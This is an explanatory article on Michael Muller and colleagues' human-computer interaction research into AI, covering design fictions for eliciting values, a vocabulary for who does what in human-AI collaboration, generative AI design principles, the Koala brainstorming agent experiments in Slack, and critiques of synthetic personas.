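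Liao and Muller were responding to two existing approaches to embedding human values in AI, a goal they called "critical and inevitable". Some researchers wrote values into a system as rules, often taken from ethical theories such as utilitarianism. Others had the system learn values from large collections of human choices, such as people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should save. Liao and Muller doubted that a developer could use either approach to learn what mattered to the users of a particular system, such as one for childcare.

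Their story "The Nanny Bot" follows two parents who are returning to work and visit an online store to choose a robot for their baby. They copy their friends' settings and start changing attributes such as personality and skin color. The story stops there, and the participant decides what the parents choose. Six volunteers took part through interviews or writing tasks, while a group at a 2017 meeting designed the store's list of options. The interviews were better at drawing out people's reasons, while participants who wrote explored what happened afterward. Participants mentioned the expected topics of trust and accountability, but also family traditions and the child's social development. They disagreed widely about privacy and about how much the robot should decide for itself.

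A trial this small can show that the method produces useful material, but not which values are common. Liao and Muller suggested that developers could turn the results into constraints on a system, or write more precise stories to collect many decisions for a model to learn from, but they had not yet done either. "The Nanny Bot" also narrows the debate, because its fixed ending has the parents excited about their purchase. A participant can choose how the robot behaves but has to contradict the plot to conclude that the family should not buy one. The Scandinavian critics had objected to PICTIVE on similar grounds. But when another story had an orchard owner choose between robots and migrant workers, some participants resisted the choice and proposed keeping people for the most expensive apples and using robots for the rest.

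Muller also helped imagine business misuses of generative AI. The program of HAI-GEN (2020), a workshop on creative work with generative models, lists a talk on the subject by him and seven others, including Liao, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz.

### Who does what

Weisz, who had worked with Muller on the AutoAI interviews, became his regular partner in research on generative AI. In 2020 they and Werner Geyer proposed a vocabulary for describing what the person and the AI each do in a shared task. They adapted it from a list of seven actions that Spoto and Oleynik had drawn up in 2017 from descriptions of creative software: ideate, constrain, produce, suggest, select, assess and adapt. The arrangement is "mixed initiative", meaning that either the person or the computer can take the next step and perform any of the actions.

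Suppose a shop owner wants a poster. The owner constrains the design to two colors, the AI produces six versions, the owner selects one, and the AI adapts it. In a different program, the AI might suggest the colors and the owner might draw the poster. Writing out the steps makes it easier to compare two products whose makers both call them collaborative. It might show, for example, that in one of them the person only selects.

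Earlier frameworks divided initiative between humans and machines. Paul Fitts proposed rules in 1951 for assigning each kind of work to one or the other, and later researchers placed systems on a scale from full human control to full automation, as Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues recount in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (2025). Ben Shneiderman argued that a system could have high levels of both human control and automation. Muller and Weisz added in 2022 that these levels can change while someone is using the system.

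These frameworks describe what happens but give designers no guidance on how an AI should behave. The vocabulary is also more detailed than some tasks need. When Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024) applied it to real conversations in *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, they used only five kinds of action. They saw little practical difference between ideating and producing, since anyone who states an idea has also produced it.

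### From code translation to six principles

Muller and Weisz's first generative AI projects concerned programmers, partly because they worked in a software company. In *Better Together?*, a controlled experiment published in 2022, they and their colleagues asked 32 software engineers to translate code from Java to Python with and without help from a generative model. The model's translations often contained mistakes, but the engineers still made fewer errors with its help than alone. Offering several translations changed how they worked more than varying the translations' quality did. Engineers also used the generated code to learn about programming.

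That experiment measured how close people came to a known correct answer. Many uses of generative AI have no such answer, and the same request can produce different results each time. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He, Muller and colleagues, 2024) offers designers six principles, each with four strategies for applying it.

| Principle | What the designer should do | Example of a strategy |
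|---|---|---|
| Design responsibly | Solve a real problem and limit harm | Test for bias and misinformation |
| Design for mental models | Help users understand how to work with the system | Explain that outputs will vary |
| Design for appropriate trust and reliance | Help users judge when to rely on an output | Slow users down at important decisions |
| Design for generative variability | Help users manage several different outputs | Point out how the outputs differ |
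| Design for co-creation | Let users influence what the AI generates | Let both the user and the AI edit the result |
| Design for imperfection | Help users deal with flawed or unwanted outputs | Make uncertainty visible |

The team began with published research and existing products. They presented a first version of the principles at a workshop of about 50 researchers and put it in an internal IBM guide that more than 1,000 design practitioners viewed. Next, 18 practitioners at IBM looked for the principles in nine commercial applications, including ChatGPT and Midjourney, and found 286 examples. Two IBM product teams then used the principles to brainstorm a total of 102 design ideas.

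The practitioners' confusion led to some of the changes. The earlier version, *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023), had a principle called "design for human control". Some practitioners took this to cover any control on the screen, such as Photoshop's editing tools, so the team replaced it with a principle about co-creation. The 2023 version also included the displacement of people among the harms designers should guard against. In the 2024 summary, the examples of harm are bias, toxic content and misinformation. The new wording is easier to act on, but it omits displacement, the harm that would matter most to a union.

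The checks show that designers understood the principles and could get ideas from them, but not that the resulting applications were better for users. Showing that would require comparing products designed with and without the principles.

### Koala, the fourth participant

Most chatbots talk with one person and answer every message. In a group, an AI agent also has to judge whether anyone wants it to speak. To study this, Houde, Muller, Weisz and their colleagues built Koala, which joined brainstorming sessions in the workplace chat program Slack. A label marked it as an app so that nobody would mistake it for a colleague.

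Koala had a reactive version, which answered only when someone addressed it by name, and a proactive version, which could also contribute unasked. Each time a person posted a message, the proactive version drafted a reply, scored its value to the conversation from 0 to 100, and posted it if the score was high enough. The model, Llama 2, could not reliably tell whom a message was for, so the researchers added fixed rules that made Koala answer if someone named it and stay quiet if they named another participant. The proactive version was only partly proactive, because it could not post during a silence.

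Eighteen IBM employees took part in six groups of three, and the members of each group had worked together before. They brainstormed for three minutes without AI, then with reactive Koala and finally with proactive Koala, on topics such as how to improve hybrid meetings for remote participants. After each round they chose the three best ideas for an imaginary client. The researchers rotated the topics among the conditions but kept the conditions in the same order.

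Muller has since written that people accepted 30% of the ideas that Koala initiated. The paper instead reports that 33% of the *final* ideas began with Koala. Because Koala had proposed far more ideas than the people had, they accepted only about a tenth of its suggestions. The table covers the twelve rounds with AI, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Who proposed the idea | Ideas proposed | Chosen as final | Share chosen |
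|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 124 | 12 | 10% |
| People | 47 | 24 | 51% |

A person's idea was therefore about five times as likely to survive as one of Koala's. Koala still contributed a third of the winning ideas, a substantial share for one of four participants.

The researchers also traced what happened to each idea after someone proposed it. Of the 36 final ideas, 28 had involved both a person and Koala by one of the paper's counts, and 30 by another. Nonfinal ideas were much less likely to have involved both. Muller and colleagues concluded that such collaboration strongly increased an idea's chances of being chosen. The evidence for cause and effect is weak, though, because people say more in favor of ideas they already like. In 89% of cases, a supportive comment came immediately before the group chose the idea, but such a comment may just be how a group announces its choice. Ideas that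 someone tried to improve were less likely to be chosen, perhaps because the improvement drew attention to a weakness.

All 18 people preferred having Koala to working without it, and 13 liked the reactive version best. Several said it helped them get started, and nearly half praised its summaries, although about a third noticed inaccuracies in its answers or summaries. The proactive version wrote too much, too quickly. One participant compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others". Another tried to dismiss it in the chat: "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" Some people wanted the reactive version to do more.

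The preference is harder to interpret because everyone used the proactive version last, when they may have been tired and had just used a quieter one. But participants in all six groups complained about distraction, and their complaints match how the software behaved, so the order is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Nine months later, 14 of the 18 returned to try Koala II. It used the newer Llama 3 model and had instructions not to dominate the conversation. A settings panel let anyone in the group switch between the two versions, change how valuable a comment had to be before Koala II would post it, or move its replies into side threads. This time no group chose the reactive version. One participant liked having Koala II jump in because it prompted more engagement.

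The groups already found Koala II quieter and more relevant in a round they completed before seeing the settings panel, so much of the improvement probably came from the new model and instructions. People rated the settings 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but not every setting helped. Three groups moved Koala II's replies into threads to reduce distraction, then found that they had to keep checking the threads.

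Muller saw a new possibility for participatory design in the second experiment, because people could redesign the agent while working with it. He wrote that people "readily adopted" the controls. The uptake described in the paper was more modest. The moderator introduced the controls and asked each group whether to change anything, and only one group had a member who independently decided to change a setting. That person later worried about having imposed on a colleague, who did not mind. Participants also disagreed about who should be able to change the settings. One compared them to an office thermostat that only a few people may adjust, and another wanted the group to vote.

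### Tool or teammate

Muller describes the user as a "responsible, accountable, and independent actor" who chooses when to use AI. He took this idea partly from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. Schön wrote that a designer's materials "talk back", as when a sketch reveals a problem the architect had not expected. A language model replies in words, but Muller thinks a knowledgeable person should still guide the work.

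This is why he rejects the usual "human in the loop" scheme, in which an automated process prompts a person at certain points, for instance to approve a result. He argues that it makes the human respond to the needs of the AI. That fairly describes someone who spends the day working through a queue of outputs, but it fits less well when the person can stop the process, as a doctor can by refusing a recommended treatment.

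Other researchers think "tool" no longer describes what AI does. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers and found systems ranging from passive tools to cooperative partners. They argued that once AI can act without being asked, researchers need to study how initiative passes between it and the user. Houde and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14 of 16 professional designers preferred an AI that took the initiative in proposing images for a mood board. They also cite a comparison in which groups of people and AI produced more ideas than all-human groups with twice as many people, at a similar level of creativity.

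The researchers introduced Koala as a fourth participant, which made it closer to a teammate than Muller's position might suggest. Muller later acknowledged that they had assumed a creative AI should behave like a human partner, and wrote that there were good reasons to make it explicitly different.

A much larger experiment offers some support to both sides. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) randomly assigned 486 people to five ways of inventing new uses for car parts. Four groups used GPT-4.1. In the model-led group, each person wrote an idea of up to ten words and the model developed it. In the question group, the model offered three alternatives based on analogies, then asked questions that made the person develop one. Specialists from a carmaker rated the ideas.

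| Condition | Idea quality | Diversity of ideas | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model develops the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Letting the model lead produced good ideas with little effort, but the ideas were similar and people felt less ownership of them. In a sample of conversations, 90% of the people in this group accepted the model's version without developing it further. Questions also raised quality significantly and did not reduce diversity. They reduced people's sense of ownership less, but took more effort. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. Both approaches again raised quality, and a model-led version with several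 rounds avoided much of the loss of diversity.

These results support Muller's concern for keeping people involved, but they are less encouraging about simply giving people a tool and leaving them in charge. The ordinary chatbot came closest to that, and it did not significantly improve quality in either experiment. Muller would probably reply that he means skilled people, whereas the participants were online recruits with no particular expertise. Still, in the successful alternative, people answered questions generated by the model, so whether the person has to think may matter more than who controls each step.

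Research on group chat also supports a middle course. Participants in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) preferred a moderately active agent, finding a more selective one too passive and one that talked constantly disruptive. In *Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots* (2025), a study with 48 people, chatbots helped users build on one another's ideas, but the researchers concluded that groups would still need human facilitators for the social side. *ChatMuse* (2026) describes the commercial meeting assistants in Teams and Zoom as reactive.

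Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models of late 2026. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Better models should make fewer of Koala's factual mistakes, but they won't necessarily fix the main complaint about the proactive version, which was that it left people too little time to think. Longer tasks also make Muller's position harder to put into practice. A programmer who chooses between two translations can understand both, but one who receives a day's worth of code from an agent is accountable for many decisions that the agent made unobserved.

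### Stand-ins, muses and moral advice

Muller's recent projects mostly give AI a narrower role than Koala's. With John Richards and others, he tested a "creative muse" that advises and challenges a human creator. In 2025 he, Heloisa Candello and Jessica He developed scripts that help user researchers analyze interviews. A researcher can run several kinds of analysis, ask for evidence or confidence ratings, and interrupt at any point. The scripts return several interpretations, so the researcher has to choose among them.

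Muller is more critical of AI that replaces the people designers are supposed to consult. A persona is a profile of an imagined typical user, and a synthetic persona is one that a language model generates or acts out so that a design team can question it instead of a real user. He and Katie Seaborn criticized the practice in a 2025 workshop paper, "Stepford Twins and Potemkin Engineering". The title refers to the obedient replicas in *The Stepford Wives* and the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

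Muller's earlier work supplies a good argument against such stand-ins. The telephone operators' skill was missing from the established descriptions of their job, so a model trained on those descriptions would probably have left it out too. A synthetic operator also has no job at stake and no union to check the findings. A team might still use one to rehearse its interview questions, provided it then interviews real operators.

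Muller has not objected to every use of AI voices, however. Also in 2025, he, Weisz and Kush Varshney presented Story Arena, in which several AI agents together write a story about the future of software engineering. In the earlier design fictions, potential users filled in the missing part of the story. People can discuss a story written by agents, but the story is not evidence of what software engineers want.

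Muller's current project, with co-authors Varshney and Katelyn Morrison, uses contrasting agents and leaves the decision to a person. He intended it as an alternative to the "artificial moral advisor", an AI that the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed to help people make moral judgments. People who hear the agents disagree may find it harder to treat the AI as an oracle. But whoever sets up the agents chooses which views they represent and how persuasively they argue, so a panel can steer someone as effectively as a single adviser. One of the two papers under revision is about ethical conversations among agents and a person. The other, led by Morrison, is about decisions in teams of people and AI with diverse values.
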